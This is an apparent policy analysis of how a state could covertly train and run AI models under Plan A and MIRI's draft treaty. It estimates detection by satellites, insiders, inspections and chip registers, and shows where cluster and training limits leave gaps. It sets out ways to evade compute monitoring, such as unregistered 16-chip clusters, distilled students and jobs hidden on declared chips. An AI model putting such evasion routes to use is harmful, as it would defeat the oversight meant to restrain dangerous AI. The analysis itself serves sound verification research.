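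Plan A assumes that someone will cheat. One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a state that hid 1.5% of its chips would still be expected to need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The plan is meant to preserve this margin by letting permitted computing grow while restricting progress in algorithms. A reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives the reason: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't".

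One critic asked why the covert project would need more than ten years for work that an unrestricted race would finish in about one. The answer was that it has far fewer chips. With 1/200 as many chips for research, it would need 200 years if progress were proportional to computing. A slowdown of 10 to 14 times assumes that progress grows with roughly the square root of computing, so the scenario is already generous to the covert project. But nobody has measured that relationship near this scale, and a major new algorithm could invalidate it. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

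The estimate also concerns a race to superintelligence. For most other purposes, 500,000 H100-equivalents is a huge deployment. It could run about five million teacher agents, 500 times as many as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Under Plan A, the better protection against such a deployment is that other countries would also have good models and run far more copies of them. Those countries could find many of the same software flaws first, and a secret proof or code-breaking method might not stay unique for long.

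### Whether a better model can outweigh fewer copies

The covert project might have a better model than anyone else. Ord's rule gives a rough idea of how much better it would have to be. Let *R* be the number of chips its rivals have for each covert chip, and *L* the ratio of the covert model's training computing to theirs. The rivals can compensate for their weaker model by using *L*^(1/0.7) times as much inference per task. The two sides then do the same amount of work at the same quality when

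*L* = *R*^0.7.

This assumes that the models cost the same per token. Developers usually put part of any extra training computing into a larger model, though, and Ord notes that ten times as much training then raises the cost of inference about threefold. On that assumption the covert model needs a larger lead:

| Rivals' chips per covert chip | Training lead needed, at equal cost per token | Training lead needed, with a larger model |
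|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| 200 | 41-fold | 300-fold |
| 2,000 | 200-fold | 3,600-fold |

These numbers are very uncertain because Ord gives a range of 3 to 10 for the value of extra inference. At equal cost per token, the lead needed against 200 chips could be from 14-fold to 200-fold. Distillation can move a covert developer from the last column towards the middle one, if the student model keeps the skills that matter.

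Whether such a lead is possible depends mostly on the agreement. At the speed assumed earlier for training, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If an agreement limited all other models to 10^25, the covert model would have a 31-fold lead in training compute. If both sides used the same compute per token, that lead would be enough to offset rivals having about 135 times as many chips. Under Plan A, permitted training runs continue on far more chips than the covert project has. The project might therefore never get a lead in training, and would then have to rely on better algorithms or on capabilities that the agreement forbids others to develop.

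The formula also assumes that more inference can always make up for a weaker model, which isn't true of some tasks. If the rivals' model never finds the decisive idea in a proof, a million copies may fail where a hundred copies of the covert model succeed. A large lead in quality is therefore most valuable on a few hard problems. It is much less valuable in document processing, where even a modest model does nearly all the work correctly and the side with more copies processes more.

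### A world with few chips

Some participants in the debate would rather have governments destroy a large share of the existing AI chips and of the factories and machines that make advanced chips. A defender of Plan A objected that this would make covert projects more dangerous. A hundred thousand hidden chips give little strategic advantage when the world has hundreds of millions, but might give a large one when it has almost none. By 2040 the hidden project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress.

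The arithmetic supports the objection. In a world with 200 million chips, the project would face 2,000 rival chips for each of its own. If dismantling left a million, it would face ten, and a fivefold lead in training would be enough to match its rivals' output if both sides used the same compute per token. The project's million teacher agents would be equally productive in either case, but they would face much less AI defence if the world had fewer chips.

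Supporters of dismantling replied that chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project that began in 2030 and could not get replacements would have few working chips by 2040. It could make them last longer by using only some at a time, but it would then work more slowly. The five-year figure was a commenter's impression, not a measurement, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Even if it is right, chip failure would not affect a state that wants one difficult result within a few months.

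A world full of chips is vulnerable in a different way, because states could quickly redirect the permitted computing to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* cites this criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the computing "dry tinder". States could also use it to run a covert model. A state with 2 million declared chips, 1% of the world's total in the scenario, could run 20 million teacher agents if it loaded the covert model onto them on the day it left the agreement. Until then, it would have needed to hide only the training and a small amount of testing. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the other side could destroy those data centres. That makes leaving the agreement to run a covert model less attractive, but the other side would have to respond before the agents achieved anything decisive.

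### Whether intelligence needs visible industry

One commenter gave another reason to be less afraid of covert projects, which doesn't depend on chips. To gain military power, even a very intelligent AI would normally have to build robots, use them to build better robots, and then produce more chips and drones. Other states would notice this buildup and could attack it. The commenter made an exception for an AI so advanced that it could produce invincible weapons in a basement without first building up industry.

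The argument is convincing for large-scale physical power. A robotic army needs metal, motors, batteries, factories and electricity, however efficient the model that designed it. An economy that suddenly grew much faster than its neighbours would also attract attention. Visible industry can therefore provide a warning even if the inference behind it fits on a few thousand hidden chips.

The argument is much weaker for uses that rely on equipment a state already has. A state needs no new factory to break into an adversary's networks, read its messages, predict its negotiating position or improve the software in existing missiles or drones. It could test that software under cover of ordinary military exercises, and an outside observer might see only that its weapons had become more accurate.

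Existing industry would also help a violator more under Plan A than in a world without advanced AI. Plan A projects millions to billions of permitted AI agents, rapid economic growth and large numbers of robots. Growth would therefore be less suspicious, and a covert model could take over existing machines. If governments had dismantled the chip industry, a covert project would have a larger share of the world's computing but would have to build most of the robots and factories itself.

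## What verifiers could still detect, and which rules would respond

Distillation changes the kind of site a verifier has to look for. In the running example, a million agents draw 166 MW with the teacher and about 17 MW with the student, while 10,000 agents draw 1.7 MW with the teacher and 0.17 MW with the student. Satellites are useful for finding the largest of these sites but nearly useless for the smallest. Tracing chips from the factory and reports from people who work at the site depend much less on the building's size.

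### Four sizes of site

The table uses the earlier figures of 1.66 kW per H100 and 10 teacher agents or 100 student agents per chip. The entries on detection at 10 MW and below are judgements, because the main public study of satellite images mostly covers larger sites.

| | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 60,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Teacher agents | 600,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | about 500 |
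| Student agents | 6 million | 600,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Satellite images | construction and cooling usually visible | sometimes distinctive | an ordinary building | nothing to see |
| Power and cooling | a rough estimate from outside | a large electricity customer | one business among many | less than many supermarkets |
| Inspections | can work through a short list | much better with a lead | need a lead | need an address |
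| People who know | probably hundreds | dozens or more | perhaps a dozen or two | a handful |

That study is the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Such sites often cover tens of football fields, and an analyst can pick out the data halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers. Images can also expose false statements. In April 2025 the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.

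Images are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. The study doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centres without prior information, because the buildings may look too generic. In its best example of a caught violation, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had been offered permits for 15, but someone had commissioned the flight specifically to look at that site.

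Epoch AI maps large American data centres from satellite images, building permits and other public records. In November 2025 it estimated that its map covered about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are "so obscure" that no news report, rumour or database mentions them, and that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Most sites under 100 MW aren't necessarily obscure, and an intelligence agency has sources that a nonprofit lacks. But if public researchers struggle to list sites that mostly aren't being hidden, a verifier should expect to miss some that a state is hiding.

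Cooling equipment gives the best outside estimate of how much power a site uses. Epoch AI counts the fans and measures their diameter, but the true cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, depending on how fast the fans turn. For Colossus, Epoch AI's method gave 200 to 500 MW, against a published 300 MW. This uncertainty also limits what a verifier can learn about declared sites, because an extra 10 MW of chips inside a declared 100 MW data centre would fall well within it.

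Below 10 MW, there is much less to see. Ajman's plans provide about 1,000 square metres per megawatt, so a 1 MW deployment would take the floor space of a small supermarket and a 100 kW deployment that of a large flat. Heat sensors might help. The federation's study mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, so even a roof of 100 square metres would fill about eight pixels. It is harder to tell a data centre from another warm building, such as a bakery.

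### Insiders, inspectors and spies

A technician can reveal a small site as easily as a large one, but a small site employs fewer technicians. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives is then

0.99^(people × years).

Ten people who need three months for one discovery have a 98% chance of keeping it secret. If the same ten work as a standing team for ten years, the chance falls to 37%, and with 300 people it is 5% after a single year. These figures assume that each person has a 1% chance of revealing the secret each year. That number is invented, and real insiders are not independent, since a state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Still, the calculation suggests that insiders protect much better against long-running uses than against a single quick one.

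The people who trained the model know about it too. A state can run its student model on 100 chips with a few staff, but just as many engineers, builders and guards will have worked on the secret training run. If the run occupied twenty sites, any one of those sites could lead a verifier to the model years later.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It alongside a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, includes protections meant to encourage whistleblowing. Governments would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit, and could not punish them through courts, employers or visas. But the state that most needs watching would have to honour these rules on its own territory, and asylum helps only people who can get out.

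The draft also allows short-notice inspections. A majority of an international council must approve each one, and the suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. This matters most for small sites, where the evidence may be a few servers. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

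If a country has 100 data centres large enough to host the hidden deployment, twenty random inspections a year have a 20% chance of finding it each year. The chance falls to 0.2% if the deployment could be in any of 10,000 buildings. Inspectors looking for a 100 kW site therefore depend almost entirely on information from others.

Intelligence services can look for signs that the model is being used instead of looking for its chips. People have to give the agents their tasks and receive the results. If the agents break into foreign networks, they may leave traces that differ from those of human hackers. The draft treaty permits signals and cyber intelligence for checking compliance and forbids deliberate concealment. These methods don't depend on how much power the model uses, but they do depend on its purpose, because a secret mathematical result leaves no traces in anyone else's systems.

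### Chips outside any inventory

A complete register of AI chips would, in principle, let verifiers detect a deployment of any size, but existing records are far from complete. Every H100 could be recorded as it left the factory, so 60 missing chips would be as detectable as 60,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China in breach of American export controls. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted by the end of 2025, though most of the allegations are unproven in court. Epoch AI's central guess is that such sources catch 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%). It combines the result with a separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, to reach a final figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000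 to 1.6 million.

Plan A estimates how much AI computing power China could obtain by cheating on an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, does so competently, and faces competent American enforcement. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, or 200,000 to 2.8 million of the scenario's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents. The median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

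| Chips outside the inventory | H100-equivalents | Teacher agents | Student agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China through 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 2.9 million | 29 million |
| Smuggled to China through 2025, median | 660,000 | 6.6 million | 66 million |
| Smuggled to China through 2025, high estimate | 1.6 million | 16 million | 160 million |
| Diverted before Plan A, low estimate | 200,000 | 2 million | 20 million |
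| Diverted before Plan A, high estimate | 2.8 million | 28 million | 280 million |

Even the lowest of these estimates, 200,000 hidden chips, is twice the 100,000 that a million teacher agents need and 2,000 times the 100 that 10,000 student agents need. Distillation hardly matters at this scale, because a state with that many chips can run the teacher.

The smuggling figures are weaker evidence about a treaty than they look, though. American officials can't locate these chips, but Chinese officials may know where most of them are. Selling them is legal inside China, and reporters easily found dozens of vendors. If China joined an agreement, it would have to register the chips, and inspectors could start with the vendors' customers. Most of the smuggled chips are presumably used for ordinary commercial work in sizeable data centres. At H100 power levels, 660,000 of them would draw over a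 gigawatt, and no state could spread that load across scattered flats and supermarkets. Plan A's figures avoid this problem, but they are judgements about the future.

One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and 200 chips could serve 20,000 student agents. Larger purchases attract more attention. Nvidia carried out an on-site inspection because of a broker's $120 million order, yet Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes that broker's 2,400 chips.

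The median of 660,000 chips is about 3% of the world's total, which implies a total of roughly 22 million. A register of that size could miss at most 0.45% of the chips and still rule out a teacher deployment with a million agents. To rule out 10,000 student agents, it could miss at most 0.0005%. The first level of accuracy is conceivable with serious effort, but the second is not, because more than 0.0005% of the chips are probably in warehouses awaiting repair.

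### What MIRI's limits would catch

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains the proposal and its limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and later training of a finished model above 10^23. The 10^23 limit covers any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 in advance and wait for approval. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under international monitoring.

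DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times as many as the treaty would allow for a new model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of training produces a more capable model. They chose the cluster limit partly for practical reasons, since few private individuals own sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

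Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations at the speed assumed earlier, which is slow for training a frontier model, but they can run inference for many agents. The example's student runs on groups of four chips, and each group serves 400 agents, so 16 chips serve 1,600 agents and draw 27 kW. The cluster doesn't exceed the limit, so nobody has to register it. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens per second instead of the assumed 5,000, the cluster would serve 640 agents, and if each agent needed 5 GB of cache, it would serve 176.

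At 4 bits per parameter, the teacher fits on the cluster too. At 500 tokens per second per chip, the cluster could serve about 160 teacher agents. If OpenAI's model resembled the teacher, this one unregistered cluster could, in a little over six months, write as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes result took. The covert model can therefore run outside MIRI's proposed monitoring system without being distilled.

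MIRI has already tightened the definition once, for a different reason. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the first version let a violator train one model on thousands of small clusters connected over the internet, each just below the limit. The new version also requires clusters with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to be registered. According to a simulation, this nearly doubles the cost of such a training run, and the violator would need five times as many clusters. MIRI expects the run to need tens of thousands of clusters, and thinks some of the technicians who visited them would talk.

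The change also affects inference. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory, at 141 GB. Under the first version, a state could have kept 16 of them unregistered, with a combined 2,256 GB, enough to hold the teacher at 8 bits. Under the new version it can keep only nine. But the memory limit does little to stop a state from running many small clusters, each with its own copies of a model. Training clusters have to exchange data constantly to produce a single model, whereas agents on separate tasks have little to exchange. The treaty forbids splitting up chips to avoid registration, but an inspector who found one small cluster would have less evidence connecting it to others.

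How far the limits on training cover distillation depends on whether running the teacher model counts as training. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. Distillation changes only the student's parameters, but running the teacher may use most of the computing.

| Route to the student | Operations for the student alone | Operations including the teacher | Result under the draft |
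|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities over 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 | banned if the teacher counts, otherwise needs approval |
| Pruning the teacher, then 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^23 | banned if the teacher counts, otherwise needs approval |
| Fine-tuning a published model on 8 billion tokens | 5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 | allowed without a report |

The first row assumes that the student starts from random weights. If the student started from a model that existed before the treaty, the lower limit of 10^23 would apply and the run would be illegal on either reading. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than any of the limits. Adding a round of on-policy distillation ten times the size of Alibaba's would take at most about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, which is enough to require a report but well below the threshold for the ban.

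A state that secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations has already exceeded the main limit 300 times over, so another prohibition will hardly deter it. A new rule is useful only if it gives inspectors something more to find. The two larger routes would give them that if the state has to run them on declared chips. On a single cluster of 16 H100s, matching probabilities over 10 trillion tokens would take nearly 13 years. Fine-tuning would take about two weeks on the same cluster, and it looks like what thousands of companies do legally.

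### Lower thresholds

The obvious response is to require registration of smaller clusters. The table shows what each limit would leave outside the system, if the memory limit falls in proportion and H100s cost what they did in 2025:

| Largest unregistered cluster | Cost of its chips | Student agents | Clusters for 10,000 student agents | Teacher at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 1,280 GB | $500,000 | 1,600 | 7 | fits, 160 agents |
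| 8 H100s, 640 GB | $250,000 | 800 | 13 | does not fit |
| 4 H100s, 320 GB | $125,000 | 400 | 25 | does not fit |
| 2 H100s, 160 GB | $62,500 | 120 | 84 | does not fit |

Halving the limits looks like the best trade-off here. It would force the teacher into registered clusters, or into undeclared ones whose existence is itself a violation, and the only new burden would fall on owners of 9 to 16 H100s. The benefit comes from the memory limit, since the model's size in memory determines whether it fits at all. It applies only to very large models; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at about 374 GB, would still fit within the halved limit of 640 GB.

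Lowering the limit on cluster size further would help less and would begin to cover ordinary equipment. Only a limit of a single chip would stop the student, and even that wouldn't stop a smaller student with 10 billion parameters in total, which would fit on one H100. Five high-end gaming chips with 32 GB each have 160 GB of memory, so a limit at that level could apply to a small animation studio. It's unclear whether the limit would cover these chips, because MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming chips don't use, while the new definition refers to accelerator memory, which would include theirs.

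A fixed limit also weakens with time. If the capability available from each chip triples every year, as in the central estimate for open models, a cluster of 16 H100s will do in a year what 48 do now. To keep unregistered clusters from becoming more capable, the limit would have to fall to about 5 H100s after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. *If Anyone Builds It* allows for this by letting the head of the treaty's agency change the limits on training and cluster size immediately in an emergency, but the council would have to approve any change that lasts longer than 30 days.

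Adjustable limits create difficulties. If they were lowered, owners who bought equipment legally would have to declare it or give it up a year later. The agency would have to monitor many more places, although the draft requires governments to gather their chips into few enough sites for inspectors to cover. Mistakes would also be more dangerous, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and it allows sabotage or military action as a last resort. That presumption is harsh but understandable at 10^24 operations. A limit of about 5 × 10^20, low enough to catch the fine-tuning in the example, would apply the same presumption to a graduate student using one H100 for two weeks.

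### Rules on distillation

A rule could target distillation by counting the computing used to train the teacher toward the student's total. Any student of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would exceed the limit, however little computing its own training used. This would remove the ambiguity over whether the teacher's computing counts and, on paper, close the gap for fine-tuning.

The rule wouldn't help anyone find the student, but it might still matter after a discovery. Suppose an informer hands over the weights of a model with 10 billion active parameters. The owner could claim to have trained it legally, and its size would support the claim. If tests showed that it was much better than anything developers could make within the limits, the council could use the rule to treat possession as a breach without first proving who trained the teacher and where.

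The burden would fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. Many good models from before the treaty, including DeepSeek-R1, took more than 10^24 operations to train, so companies could no longer use them to teach their own small models. It would also be hard to define what counts as distillation. AI-written text is all over the internet, and a developer who trains on web pages may use a great deal of it without knowing which model wrote it.

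Rules on distillation work better for models that outsiders are allowed to use. A company that offers such a model can monitor its customers and refuse to answer questions in dangerous fields, which makes it harder for covert projects to copy the model's skills. It is unclear how much these measures achieve, and *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists better ways to limit the gains from distillation as a question that still needs research. These measures do not restrain a state that distils its own model.

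### Limits on efficiency research

*If Anyone Builds It* goes further than most proposals by restricting research. The draft covers training methods for consumer hardware, the design of more efficient AI chips, and work that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

If this worked, it would delay covert use considerably. In the earlier calculation, a state that can hide 1,000 H100s has to wait about 4 years to run a million agents if efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. If restrictions cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the wait is about 11 years. No plausible change to the cluster limit would have as large an effect, and the restrictions would delay even states whose chips nobody has found.

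The draft has a gap in its coverage of inference. It restricts improvements in the "methods used to create frontier models", and its definition of those methods excludes any that don't change a model's parameters. It gives prompting as an example of an excluded method, but the same wording could exempt speculative decoding, better cache management and most other serving software. The draft would cover compact caches and mixture-of-experts designs, because developers build them into the model. A one-line change to the definition could include serving software, but it would also regulate a great deal of ordinary programming.

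For enforcement, the draft proposes interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. It suggests this is manageable by citing the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model. But far more people can improve serving software, and they need only a few chips to test their ideas. A treaty also cannot withdraw what researchers have already published, which includes nearly every technique in this example.

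The restrictions would raise prices and electricity use for honest users. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry. A ban on making permitted models cheaper would be especially hard to defend to the public, since governments have declared those models safe.

### Better chip records

A more complete inventory reduces the number of chips a state can hide for any purpose. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would give governments 120 days to find and register every large cluster. They would then update the register every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Monitoring would begin in the factories that make the chips and their high-bandwidth memory, giving verifiers a second count to compare with the register.

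For chips already sold, governments need a way to check that each one is where its owner claims. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington about a comparison of five kinds of method. Only two met its criteria of verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. These were physical inspection and measuring how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method. Feldgoise recommends inspections for following up suspicious results and warns that the signal method also has serious limitations.

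Governments may need more than 120 days to introduce whichever method they choose. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines near-term measures as those that governments could introduce in about a year, and it covers only exports.

Location checks don't show what a chip is running, so a state could run its covert model on declared chips, in the right building, among thousands of legal jobs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its purpose and chip-hours. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Their proposal is about how much computing companies use to improve AI, but if a treaty's records had a similar error, it would amount to 120,000 chips for a state that declared 2 million. That is more chips than a million teacher agents need.

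Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more basic objection that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it and small models are becoming more valuable. The argument is about export controls, which one country imposes on another, whereas an agreement that both had signed would at least make hidden chips illegal in the country that holds them. The point about small models applies to both export controls and such an agreement.

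Better records are still worth having because they could slow the most dangerous covert work, such as AI research. Larsen's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power makes progress in AI research six times more slowly, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If an inventory reduced a covert project from 1.5 million chips to 150,000, research that would have taken two years could take twelve. But the remaining chips would still be 1,500 times as many as 10,000 student agents need.

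### More effort before the model exists

Verifiers' effort is better spent on detecting training, because small deployments are so hard to find. A student model has to be distilled from a teacher, and the secret training run in the example used 100,000 chips for three months. The clusters that could run 10,000 student agents have a thousandth as many chips.

For declared chips, If Anyone Builds It lists cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and permanent inspectors. The agency could also rerun a sample of declared jobs at its own facility to check that they give the same results. This also helps against covert inference, because the outputs won't match if a state claims that its chips are running a permitted model when they are running a secret one. Where no method gives enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off.

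Inspectors who can see this much may also see military secrets, customers' data and valuable code. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal, and expect inspectors to need physical access until better security devices exist. They also concede that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. If training needs fewer chips each year, the advantage of monitoring it shrinks, although it starts from a ratio of a thousand to one.

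Limits on new training can't remove models that already exist, and a state may have finished a powerful model before it signed, or stolen one. The ban on later training above 10^23 operations keeps the state from improving such a model very much by brute force. It would still allow about 50 fine-tuned students like the one in the example, even if their training counted towards a single total, which the draft doesn't require. To detect these models, an agreement would have to rely on finding the hidden chips or hearing from someone who knows about them.
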